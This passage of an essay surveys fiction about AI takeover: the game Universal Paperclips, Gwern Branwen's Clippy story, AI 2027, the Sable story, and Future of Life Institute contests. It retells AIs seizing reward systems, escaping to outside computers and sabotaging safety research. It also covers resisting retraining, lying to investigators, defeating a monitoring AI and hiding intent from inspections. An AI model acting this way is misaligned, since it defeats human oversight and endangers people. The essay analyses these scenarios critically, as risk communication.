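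50 Years of Text Games includes a screen from late in the game. The player has launched 2,385 probes, which have had 77.6 octillion descendants, and has explored less than 0.01% of the universe. The player has lost 8.8 octillion probes to hazards, 5.9 octillion to value drift and 1.16 octillion to combat. A small animated display by the designer Bennett Foddy shows the fighting, but the game presents most of the war as losses subtracted from the probe count.

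The player is now in the human supervisors' earlier position, as the Vice essay observes, and has to trust capable machines to get anything done. The drifters also introduce something close to inner misalignment, which stories usually leave out. They ended up with a different goal from their maker's, even though nobody gave them a badly worded order. The game doesn't explain how this happens, and perhaps it doesn't need to, since it is made of numbers.

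### The last paperclips

Eventually the drifters lose, and the player uses up the rest of the universe. A message from the Emperor of Drift then appears in the list that normally shows upgrades. The Emperor calls the player "obedient and powerful" and points out that with no matter left, the player has no purpose. The Emperor offers exile in a new universe. A player who accepts starts the game again with a small advantage, such as 10% more demand for paperclips.

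A player who refuses gets rid of the drifters for good, and the only material left is the machine itself. The player dismantles the probes, then the drones, the factories, the computers and finally the memory, and one panel after another disappears from the screen. Only the original button and a little wire remain, enough to make 92 paperclips by hand in the Vice essay and 120 in Schmalzer's account. The final total is 30 septendecillion, a three followed by 55 zeros. JavaScript can't store a number that large precisely enough to register a single extra paperclip, so Lantz wrote code that changes individual digits on the display.

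The Vice essay describes removing the panels as close to body horror. Removing them also illustrates very clearly what an instrumental goal is. The machine has spent the whole game protecting and enlarging itself because that led to more paperclips. Once this no longer produces more paperclips, the machine's only remaining use is as wire to make them.

### Does playing it make the argument?

Lantz calls the game "playable philosophy", based on the idea that rules can make an argument. Schmalzer uses a similar theory from Bogost, that a game represents how something works through its own workings, so the player learns the claim by operating the game. Players of *Universal Paperclips* realize that they have spent hours serving a pointless goal, whereas Bostrom has to persuade his readers that a great intelligence could do so.

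In a podcast interview, Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz described the player as an intelligent human being who is nevertheless "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". He wants the player first to feel what it is like to serve a goal "that you didn't invent, but now you would die for", and then to step back, find this interesting, and wonder what else in life is like it. He compares the experience to looking at a painting, which absorbs people in looking and also lets them notice how looking works. When the interviewer asked whether the average player really takes this away, Lantz admitted that it might be "something that's not really happening", but said it was what he wanted from games.

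Schmalzer focuses mostly on how the player comes to pursue the goal. Schmalzer argues that because a computer's rules are inflexible, players must learn to think in a way that suits them. Most games disguise this. Someone playing *Super Mario Bros.* is following a program's rules but sees a plumber jumping over turtles. In *Universal Paperclips* the player's character is also a computer following rules, so the player and the character are under the same instruction.

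The rest of the explanation comes from research on gambling. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied slot machine players, describes a "machine zone" in which worries and even awareness of the body fade, and it becomes hard to tell whether the person or the machine is acting. Schmalzer argues that incremental games produce the same state. The numbers go up faster and faster, so the excitement never quite wears off and the player comes to need it. The player also keeps thinking about the game after leaving the room, while it continues to run.

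But Schmalzer cautions that players never experience the machine's point of view, because the game translates everything they see. A computer can keep count of its paperclips without buttons or a screen. Players can get a sense of how a computer operates, but they learn more about their own dealings with computers.

The machine zone also isn't much like being a paperclip maximizer. Schüll's gamblers describe watching as if hypnotised while the machine plays, whereas a maximizer never stops working out which action will lead to the most paperclips. Parts of the game do feel like playing a slot machine, but others involve a lot of calculation, as the length of Fandom's strategy guide shows. Schmalzer didn't study any players, and the evidence for the trance is a close reading of the game and three headlines from reviews that call it addictive. The headlines are good evidence that reviewers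 had trouble stopping, but people can have trouble stopping without being in a trance.

### Who wants the paperclips?

The most obvious objection to this idea is that the player is conscious. Bostrom's machine needs no feelings, but the game keeps its player making paperclips by giving them feelings. A player could easily finish the game believing that a dangerous AI would crave paperclips as they did. Bostrom objected to the word "drives" because it encourages that mistake.

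The plot itself survives the objection. The three questions have the same answers for it as for the thought experiment. The first piece of advice in Fandom's strategy section is to get an autoclicker, which presses the button for the player. A slightly better program could make all the other choices too, and the universe would end the same way without anyone wanting anything.

But Lantz says people make the number go up because it's fun, which means paperclips aren't their final goal. They will stop when the game is no longer fun, just as the civilization Yudkowsky imagined being paid for paperclips would stop making them when the payments ended. One player on the TouchArcade forum called it an excellent game but said they were deleting it, after losing a lot of sleep and getting nothing done for two days. A paperclip maximizer could never do that, since it has no other goal for the paperclips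 to interfere with. So the game gives people first-hand experience of using their intelligence for something pointless, but they still have to imagine a mind that wants nothing else.

The game also requires some of the player's ruthlessness, because nobody can reach the second stage without releasing the HypnoDrones. The Vice essay mentions that some players prefer to keep running a paperclip business, but the story doesn't continue for them. That makes the game a poor guide to how likely the disaster is.

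*Universal Paperclips* is better at showing what such a disaster might look like from the inside. In a comment for Wired, quoted in *50 Years of Text Games*, Yudkowsky praised the game for making people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". This is generous, given Schmalzer's point about the screen and Yudkowsky's own dislike of the paperclip factory. But players are busy with the wire supply and may take a while to notice that no people are left, whereas a film would have to keep people off screen, and its audience would notice.

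### What people took from it

Several reviewers understood the game's point about AI. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be a huge danger to humanity* explained that a superintelligence could endanger people without opposing them. The reviewer in Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* described humanity as a minor obstacle to the machine's spread through the universe, and thought the theme was ideal for the exponential growth of clicker games. The novelist Charles Yu, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, went further and said that a machine takeover might not resemble a story. Both reviews quote Bostrom's 2003 paper, though, so it's hard to know how much their writers learned from playing and how much from reading about the idea afterwards.

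Other reviewers drew different lessons from the game. Business Insider's *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson in how artificial intelligence will make us unnecessary* is about automation, and its writer noticed how soon it becomes more efficient to let the machines do the work. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* describes thinking about one's motivations in life and how small one is. The long Vice essay takes the game to be about desire and what happens to people who optimise for one thing, and goes on to discuss markets and governments. The reviewer in How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* stopped looking down on clicker games.

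Many people couldn't stop playing. An early write-up in Vice lists the writer's mistakes on the night the game came out, beginning with taking a phone to bed. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* had meant to take a quick look but got drawn in, and also noticed something sinister and funny underneath. The genre has long faced the question of whether a game that hooks people can also criticise games that hook people, since *Cow Clicker* was a parody that thousands enjoyed as a game. Lantz answers that his version asks for no further payments and has an end. A poster on the TouchArcade forum praises exactly these two things and calls it the best clicker they have played, but doesn't seem to regard it as a criticism of anything.

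The main alternative to the AI reading is that the paperclip machine represents capitalism. One commentator quoted by 50 Years of Text Games found the parallel hard to escape, arguing that financial markets are already an intelligence that nobody controls, remaking the planet for profit. A player's online notes, also titled *Universal Paperclips*, label the first stage "How to win capitalism". When PCGamesInsider.biz suggested that the ending was the ultimate conclusion of consumerism, Lantz agreed that the game contained such themes but said he wasn't trying to convey a specific message. He described the game as examining the gap between what people can do and what they should do.

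The first stage supports this reading well, since the player drives up demand, buys the main competitor, plays the stock market and bribes the supervisors. The later stages fit less well, because the HypnoDrones abolish money and a company without customers has no profits. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* avoids this problem by treating the story as horror about accumulation, whether of dollars or paperclips. It notes that players have to retrain themselves early on to care about paperclips instead of dollars. This view is compatible with the reading about AI, because a market and a maximizer can both be very good at increasing a quantity that leaves out most of what people care about, and neither has to be conscious to do it.

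Rhizome's essay also doubts the AI scenario itself, arguing that a machine clever enough to take over would surely be able to interpret what its makers had wanted, and would see human beings as a resource worth keeping. Bostrom's example of the sponsor and the electrodes is a counterexample to the first point, since a machine can know what people wanted and still have no reason to do it. On the second point, the machine in *Universal Paperclips* does treat people as a resource, and looks after them very well, until it can make paperclips without customers.

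## How do writers in the AI safety field tell the story in prose?

*Universal Paperclips* starts with a working machine and never explains who built it, why it makes paperclips or how its supervisors failed to foresee what it would do. Writers in and around the AI safety field have tried to fill these gaps in prose. Much of their work consists of takeover scenarios, which are fictional accounts of how an AI could gain control, told step by step with dates and meant to be plausible.

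Four works show a change in where the machine's goal comes from. In the fan fiction "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a programmer states the goal in a single sentence. Training produces the goal, without anyone choosing it, in Gwern Branwen's Clippy story (2022), the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) and the story of an AI named Sable in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025).

### A goal that somebody chose

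"Friendship is Optimal", by a writer who goes by Iceman, uses characters from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. In the story, according to its TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro hires a games studio to make an official online game. The studio's head, an AI expert named Hanna, builds an artificial version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. Satisfying everybody's values is quite close to what a careful AI researcher might ask for, and the ponies are included because Hasbro is paying for a *My Little Pony* game.

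The AI, called CelestAI, first befriends the players, then offers to move their minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies. Hanna's rules require consent, so it works out what each person needs to hear to say yes. As people leave, the jobs and services that everyone else relies on disappear, and the offer gets harder to refuse. When no humans remain outside the game, CelestAI turns the Earth and then other planets into computers to run it.

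This is a catastrophe for anyone the goal leaves out, though it's reasonable to ask whether it is one for the people inside, who are happy. CelestAI comes across planets that give off complex radio signals, finds nothing on them that fits its definition of a human, and uses them as raw material. The plot depends on the princess's skill at persuasion, not on whether there is any feeling behind her kind manner. On the three-question test, the answers are no, yes and yes.

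### Goals that came out of training

Branwen, who writes about machine learning, set out to depict a fast AI takeover using effects researchers had already observed. The story's title, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, adapts the catchphrase of Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook starts an overnight training run for a system named HQU and goes out drinking. The run is just small enough to be exempt from a reporting rule, so no one reviews it. HQU's goal is reward, the score the training software gives it for doing well at a huge variety of tasks.

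During the night HQU forms the concept of being an agent in a world and realizes that its reward comes from another piece of software, which it might be able to change. It also reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy that behaves well until it's strong enough to take over. HQU has learned to predict text by playing the part of whoever wrote it, and Clippy's circumstances match its own, so it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. A later session includes a review of a universe-wide game about paperclips, presumably Lantz's. HQU works out how much reward Clippy would get by seizing the computers that keep its score. The amount is so large that, as in Pascal's wager, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. HQU starts to lean towards acting as Clippy would, and then counts its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy.

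Clippy then copies itself to outside computers, steals money, rents computing power and spreads to about a billion devices. A government AI, LevAIthan, notices. Its designers made it safe by splitting it into small parts whose messages people can read, which also makes it slow. When it tells its managers to push the red button, they run it again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it while they wait. Governments shut down much of the internet, which mostly hurts the companies that obey. Clippy finishes training a far more capable successor, which kills humanity with microscopic machines and then launches the remaining missiles, apparently towards the stars.

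*AI 2027* replaces the lone researcher with a company, the White House and a Chinese rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Scott Alexander and colleagues on April 3, 2025. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it more readable. Their fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AIs mainly to speed up its own research. OpenBrain has a written document, the Spec, that describes how the AIs should behave, but the company cannot check whether an AI has internalized it.

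*AI 2027* explains in unusual detail how an AI's goals gradually go wrong. Training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of it rewards honesty, but when nobody can check the answer, it can't tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. The AI also learns that gathering information and resources, and impressing people, helps with almost any task. At first it pursues these things in order to be a helpful assistant. Reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computing power, so training slowly removes this step, and the AI comes to pursue them for their own sake. Agent-4, the fourth system, ends up wanting roughly to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. *AI 2027* compares it to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulations as an annoyance.

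Agent-4 appears in September 2027. It sabotages the research that could expose it and gets caught, though the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team writes a memo, somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, with the Chinese company two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and makes itself indispensable to the government through ordinary lobbying and very good advice. In 2029, Agent-5 strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which both present to the world as a peace agreement. The resulting system gives people cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, then kills them with biological weapons in mid-2030 because they are in the way of its factories. It also breeds humanlike creatures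 that sit in office-like rooms all day and excitedly approve of everything, because training had taught Agent-4 to seek approval, among other things.

The last of the four is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company named Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model called Sable. Unlike earlier AIs, Sable has a lasting memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and doesn't reason in English. Galvanic leaves it running on famous mathematical problems. Sable has preferences that nobody intended, and when it realizes that further training might change them, it finds a way to protect them. Later it gets copies of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, earns money, recruits human helpers and sets off a pandemic. The survivors need AI labour to keep society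 running, which gives Sable the machines and factories it lacks. Eventually it becomes a superintelligence and uses up the Earth.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never reduces Sable's preferences to anything as neat as paperclips. The book's website explains that the story is meant to show how an AI is liable to end up with weird and unintended preferences. Both Sable and Agent-4 then face the same problem as their makers: each could build something smarter than itself, but can't be sure that the new system would share its goals. Sable waits, while Agent-4 puts most of its effort into solving the problem. This plot device works well because it gives the machine a reason to be cautious and makes clear that the difficulty doesn't come from human stupidity.

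### Does anything wake up?

*AI 2027* never calls its systems conscious in the main text. It says Agent-4 "likes" succeeding at tasks, but first warns that this wording risks anthropomorphizing. In November 2027 Agent-4 comes to understand its own cognition by working out how its circuits function, and it rewrites them more efficiently. The story presents this as engineering rather than an awakening, and Agent-4 already had its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in their book that an AI can behave as though it wants something whether or not it has feelings, much as a chess program defends its queen.

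Branwen's story is harder to classify. "HQU now has an I", Branwen writes, and the catastrophe depends on it, because a system with no concept of itself could never wonder whether it was Clippy. This is self-awareness by the definition that fits Skynet, so the answer to the first question on the test is at least partly yes. But HQU gains no grievance or new desire. It still seeks reward, and has learned only where the reward comes from.

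Branwen also makes fun of the question of whether the AI is conscious. Just before humanity dies, Branwen explains in a mock-solemn paragraph that Clippy isn't really conscious and that its plans and actions are fake, but adds "(The deaths, however, are real.)" The joke is aimed at readers who would relax because the AI has no mind.

### What these writers use instead

An awakening gives a storyteller a date, a cause and a villain in a single scene. A goal that forms over months of training provides none of these, so the later writers borrow from reports, timelines and spreadsheets to make up for it.

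Writers in the field make their stories believable partly by citing research. Branwen's story first appears as plain text, full of what looks like made-up jargon, and at the end readers can switch to an annotated version with links to the research behind it. The order is clever because readers have had time to dismiss the details as invented before they see the sources. *AI 2027* has footnotes, charts, boxes that open to explain technical points, and longer supplements on when each capability might arrive. References can show that individual details are real, but they can't show that those details would combine as they do in the story. For example, HQU's big jump in ability is a case of "grokking", in which a network that has already learned its training examples suddenly finds a more general solution. Researchers have observed this in small networks, but Branwen invented the idea that a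 network could grok its way to a concept of itself overnight.

Both stories also track time explicitly. Branwen's headings run from "1 Second" through "1 Minute" and "1 Hour" to "1 Century", and the last three have no text under them because nobody is left by then. *AI 2027* goes month by month through 2027, and its dates show how much faster the machines work than the humans. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 get through a year of thinking every week, while the committee that has to judge them is still meeting.

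The memos and meetings give the characters something to do. They also replace the foolish wish of many older stories with a more believable mistake, in which several sensible people see part of the problem but none has both the evidence and the authority to act. After the vote, the safety team keeps sending urgent memos, though the company is already ignoring a pile of them. Branwen gets a similar effect from the researcher who started it all, who oversleeps, loses money on the cryptocurrency that Clippy has just drained, and spends the decisive days arguing with strangers online.

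These stories use arithmetic where an older story would have had the machine give a speech. The probability HQU assigns to being Clippy reaches 0.1% and then rises by one unit of log odds an hour. If Branwen means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, so the probability reaches 50% in about seven hours. HQU's character doesn't change in that time, and the higher probability is enough to explain why it behaves differently by the end.

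Showing the working also lets readers check it. Branwen works out how much computing Clippy has used by the end of the first week. HQU trained for one day on 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Half a billion devices running for seven days do about 107,000 times as much, which Branwen rounds to 100,000. HQU's run was about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan's, so Clippy has used 1,000 times as much as the largest human run. This is right so far, but Branwen then wrongly concludes that Clippy accounts for 90% of all the computing ever used on the largest runs and humanity for 10%. For that to be true, humanity would have to have used about 111 times as much as it used on its biggest run. If there had been one record-breaking run every 18 months, each double the last, as the story's growth rate suggests, the total would be only about twice the biggest. The error doesn't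 affect the plot, but few readers will have noticed it, and detailed arithmetic is persuasive whether or not anyone checks it.

*AI 2027*'s main addition to the form is its alternative endings. In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers isolate the copies of Agent-4 from one another, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut the system down and build a less capable one that has to reason in readable English. Humans stay in control, although a very small group holds most of the power. Two changed votes separate this ending from extinction, so the story's turning point is a human decision. The authors wrote the extinction ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, and they say that neither ending is a recommendation.

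### Does detail inform readers or mislead them?

Defenders of the form argue that a concrete story exposes assumptions that an abstract argument hides. A writer who has to describe what a superintelligence does in a given month, rather than just claim that it would find a way to win, must decide who is watching it, what they can see and why they don't act. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the events, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It reports that this work made the team far more concrete than usual discussions of the subject and changed their view of how likely some possibilities were.

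AI 2027 explains its assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with the ending can dispute a particular step. In March 2027 of the story, for example, OpenBrain's systems stop writing out their reasoning in English and start to pass themselves long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 notes that leading companies had not done this in their main models at the time of writing, and gives reasons to expect that it would become worthwhile. It adds that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more hopeful.

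Critics reply that a chain of specific steps seems more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in 1982, when they asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its scenario couldn't happen unless the first group's did too. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the scenario easier to imagine. Yudkowsky wrote about this experiment in 2007 as a warning to people who tell detailed stories about the future.

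A short multiplication shows the size of the effect. Suppose a reader of *AI 2027* finds each of these steps 80% likely, given the ones before it:

1. A company automates its own coding within a few years.
2. Its AIs stop reasoning in a form that people can read.
3. China steals one of them, which turns the work into a race.
4. Training leaves a later system with goals of its own.
5. The safety team finds only circumstantial evidence of this.
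6. The company carries on.
7. The American and Chinese systems make a deal against humanity.

If each of the seven steps has an 80% chance of happening, the probability of all seven is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. At 90% a step it's 48%, and at 70% it's 8%. A reader could find every step believable and still be right to bet against the whole story. *AI 2027* has dozens of steps, many of them assigned to a particular month.

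This is a good argument against the exact story but a weaker one against its ending, because the ending doesn't depend on every step. If China steals nothing and the two AIs never make a deal, OpenBrain's system can still take over, and the five remaining steps have a combined probability of 33%. There may also be other routes to the same ending. Ten separate routes with a 5% chance each would add up to 50%, even though a story about any one of them would be improbable. If you split any event into enough stages, give each a modest probability and multiply them, the event will look nearly impossible. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

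Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this sort of reply. They think the ending of their story is easy to predict and the path to it is hard to predict, so they don't expect events to follow Sable's path. They say they chose that path partly for the reader's sake. On the website, they explain that they picked the set-up because it's plausible and easy to write. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones, and that they could have skipped a whole chapter by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they made the company fairly careful so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. But in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they admit that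 a more careful company would have been harder to write, since it would take a much smarter AI to get past it.

The video channel AI in Context made its own version of the Sable story and published a list of the changes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling*. The retelling dropped Sable's humanlike memory and its ability to improve by running on more machines, partly for simplicity and partly because more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. If the probabilities of a story's details are multiplied together, the retelling is more probable than the original because it has two fewer inventions, though viewers may well have found it no more convincing.

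However, the appeal to other routes works only if those routes exist, and a single story is poor evidence that they do. The two endings of *AI 2027* don't help much, because both follow from the same events up to October 2027, including the superhuman coders and the misaligned Agent-4. A reader deciding which ending is more realistic isn't considering whether progress might stall in 2026 or Agent-4 might turn out to be honest. *AI 2027* invited people to write other branches and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best, but most readers will see only the two published endings.

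### When a scenario passes for a forecast

*AI 2027* invites this confusion more than the other works do. It opens with "We predict" and states that its goal is predictive accuracy. The Star's opinion column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls it a "forecast" in the headline and a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a *New York Times* podcast with Kokotajlo, one of the host's first questions was when Skynet would be fully operational.

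The title of *AI 2027* caused the most trouble. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. He also explains that when the team began writing, the timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. By the time they published, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years after the story's. The most likely year can still be an unlikely one, just as seven is the most likely total of two dice but comes up only one time in six.

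AI 2027 added a note about this to its website in November 2025, and its writers published a correction of press reports in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they had never been confident that AI as capable as people would arrive in 2027. The supplements gave their median forecasts from the start, so it would be unfair to accuse them of hiding these. But the story had to be set at some date, and readers remember the one in the title.

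Their other reply is that specific predictions let everyone see later who was right. Kokotajlo had already earned some credit as a forecaster with a scenario he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he anticipated AIs that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though he also got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the new scenario as the promised sequel, for which Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. After publication, the nonprofit offered bets to sceptics.

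### How the dates stand in late 2026

The first full check of the scenario was the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that AIs would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was two months at most. The paper also found that a chart published with the scenario had shown the wrong curve. The length of coding tasks AIs could complete was growing at 66% of the pace on that chart, but at 104% of the pace on a typical path from the model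 that was supposed to have produced it.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The team first combines predictions of the same kind, so that the many predictions about computing power don't dominate. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%. The team is also grading its own predictions, though some outsiders who had been more cautious now hold a similar view. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the team's models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. A year later, it wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

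The authors' own forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier. The forecasts are now mostly for a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is slightly less demanding than the scenario's superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

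The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the summer, puts the real pace at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, up from an earlier estimate. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. A separate calculation starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI already doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies. It assumes that the extra speed, currently 100%, doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow nineteenfold, which would take about 21 months and lead to the spring of 2028. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, is more doubtful and gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

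The scenario's clearest miss so far is in its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", where Beijing nationalizes AI research and merges the work of its best companies. The authors accept that this doesn't seem to have happened, but they still think the chapter was about right on how far China lags technically. They also expected the leading company's security to be good enough by now to stop professional criminals, and they doubt that it is.

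In July 2026 the team released a second long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they labelled more carefully, as a recommendation to governments and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Without that agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about two years after the first scenario's date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

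Other people's expectations have moved towards the original dates. Croxton (2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*) reported in November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. So the scenario's schedule looked extreme in April 2025 but now looks early by months or a few years. Almost all the predictions that have come true so far are about what AIs can do and how much money they make, and they come from the part of the story that its authors described as better grounded. Agent-4 doesn't appear until September 2027, and the record can't yet show whether a system trained like that would want what Agent-4 wants.

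## What did the Future of Life Institute's contests ask for and receive?

Most writers of takeover scenarios already worked on AI risk or had followed it for years. The Future of Life Institute sought other storytellers by running contests with cash prizes in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The first contest did not ask entrants to depict catastrophe.

### Hopeful worlds for 2045

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible, hopeful futures that include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The institute ran the contest because it considered the media's pictures of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian". The ground rules required entries to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The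 contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries.

Each team had to explain how the world got from 2022 to this future. It submitted a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year, two accounts of a day in somebody's life, short answers to set questions, and a piece of art, music or video. According to *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the institute wanted to know, for example, how the world had avoided an AI arms race and how it had kept AGI safe and controlled. So every entrant had to treat catastrophe as something people had prevented, which is hard to do without some idea of how it would have happened.

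Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland with a background in analytic philosophy, won first prize with "To Light". In the world it depicts, drones shaped like doves hand out a living medicine that cures most diseases, and everybody owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Yass recalls entering after seeing people say the requirements were impossible to meet.

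Yass's world stays safe because researchers examine each powerful AI before anyone releases it, to find out what it expects to happen. In the podcast's example, they report that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock brings governments into a global alliance, which builds a safe AGI in secure virtual workspaces. The test is about the machine's predictions, so it works the same way whether or not the machine feels anything. Yass's sample questions are extremely literal. One defines a probable human as a place with calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton, plus certain other chemicals, and asks how many the AI expects there to be in a thousand years if it gets free access to the internet tomorrow. (Human bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so a sufficiently literal machine might not find any today either. These questions are hard to write.)

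Yass admits that the test is unreliable. An AI that expected an inspection could build a "mask brain" that sincerely means well, while a small hidden part keeps the original goal and waits. Yass answers that the test only has to work some of the time, because one clear confession would frighten people into cooperating.

On the podcast, Yass describes autonomy rather than sentience, though some of the language could come from an awakening plot. Yass warns that training will one day abruptly produce a system that makes its own decisions, and then "It's alive. It's standing on its own feet". Yass argues that seeking power is a natural mathematical structure, which machine learning will tend to arrive at if people keep training stronger systems. The host asks why a machine couldn't become very clever without seeking power. Yass replies that this would be a good outcome, since people could use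 such a machine to build a safe one.

Second prize went to seven researchers from two Cambridge institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes their imagined world, in which a supercomputer under Antarctica directs a network of "Cores" that handle much of the world's administration. The Cores are too alien for people to talk to, so cheerful "Avatars" deal with the public as teachers, doctors and therapists. The Avatars "appear to have mental states", but the safety of this world doesn't depend on settling whether they do.

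Its safety depends on money and institutions. Funding for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, rises enormously from the late 2020s. Later, a United Nations agency employs officers to make sure that the central Core considers the values of many cultures. But an AI founded this agency, and some of its officers are Avatars, who constantly receive instructions from the Cores, so its oversight may not be independent.

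The other finalists varied widely. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommends one in which AGI hardly touches daily life while narrower AI remakes everything, and most people don't know or care about the difference. In Wagner's own finalist entry, prediction markets and other reforms make governments competent enough to foresee misalignment and plan for it together.

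The institute followed this contest with another hopeful one. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced a scriptwriting competition with Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that works with screenwriters, and the Writers Guild of America East. Entrants had to write the pilot of a television series set in a future where most people would like to live.

### Asking for the danger

Two years later the institute ran a contest about the threat from superintelligence instead. For *Superintelligence Imagined*, which ran from May 31 to August 31, 2024, it asked for works in any medium that would help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" It received more than 180 entries, from which nine judges chose six winners and seven honourable mentions. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but the judges' favourite impressed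 it so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000.

The judges scored entries on three criteria. The most important was how well a work conveyed the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, and the third was how easily the work could reach many people in many settings.

The institute also told entrants its own answer, that people who create agents more capable than themselves in every way should expect to lose control by default. This argument is only about ability, so an entrant who followed it closely would have had no reason to make the machine wake up, though the criteria didn't rule that out.

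### "Writing Doom", scene by scene

The grand prize went to Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film set almost entirely in one room. In it, the writers of a serious British spy drama are starting on its sixth season, and the network's executives want the villain to be an artificial superintelligence. The newcomer on the team is Max, a doctoral student in machine learning whose fan story about the show was so popular that readers petitioned to get Max into the writers' room.

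The writers first suggest villains they already know how to write: chatbots that put people out of work, AI in the hands of criminals, and autonomous weapons. Each has a human being behind it, or at least involves a familiar kind of war. Max explains that with a real superintelligence, the bad guy is the intelligence itself. The writers think this makes a poor villain, but can't agree whether that's because it would be too easy or impossible to defeat.

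They also need a motive, and someone objects that a machine can't want anything. The film deals with consciousness in the reply from Gail, the technology consultant, who compares the machine to human genes. People say that genes "want" to survive, and genes do affect the world in ways that help them spread, though they make no conscious decisions. Gail says a superintelligence could likewise pursue a goal without conscious decisions of the human kind, though she doesn't claim that it would be unconscious. That is enough for the plot, and the conversation moves on to what the goal might be.

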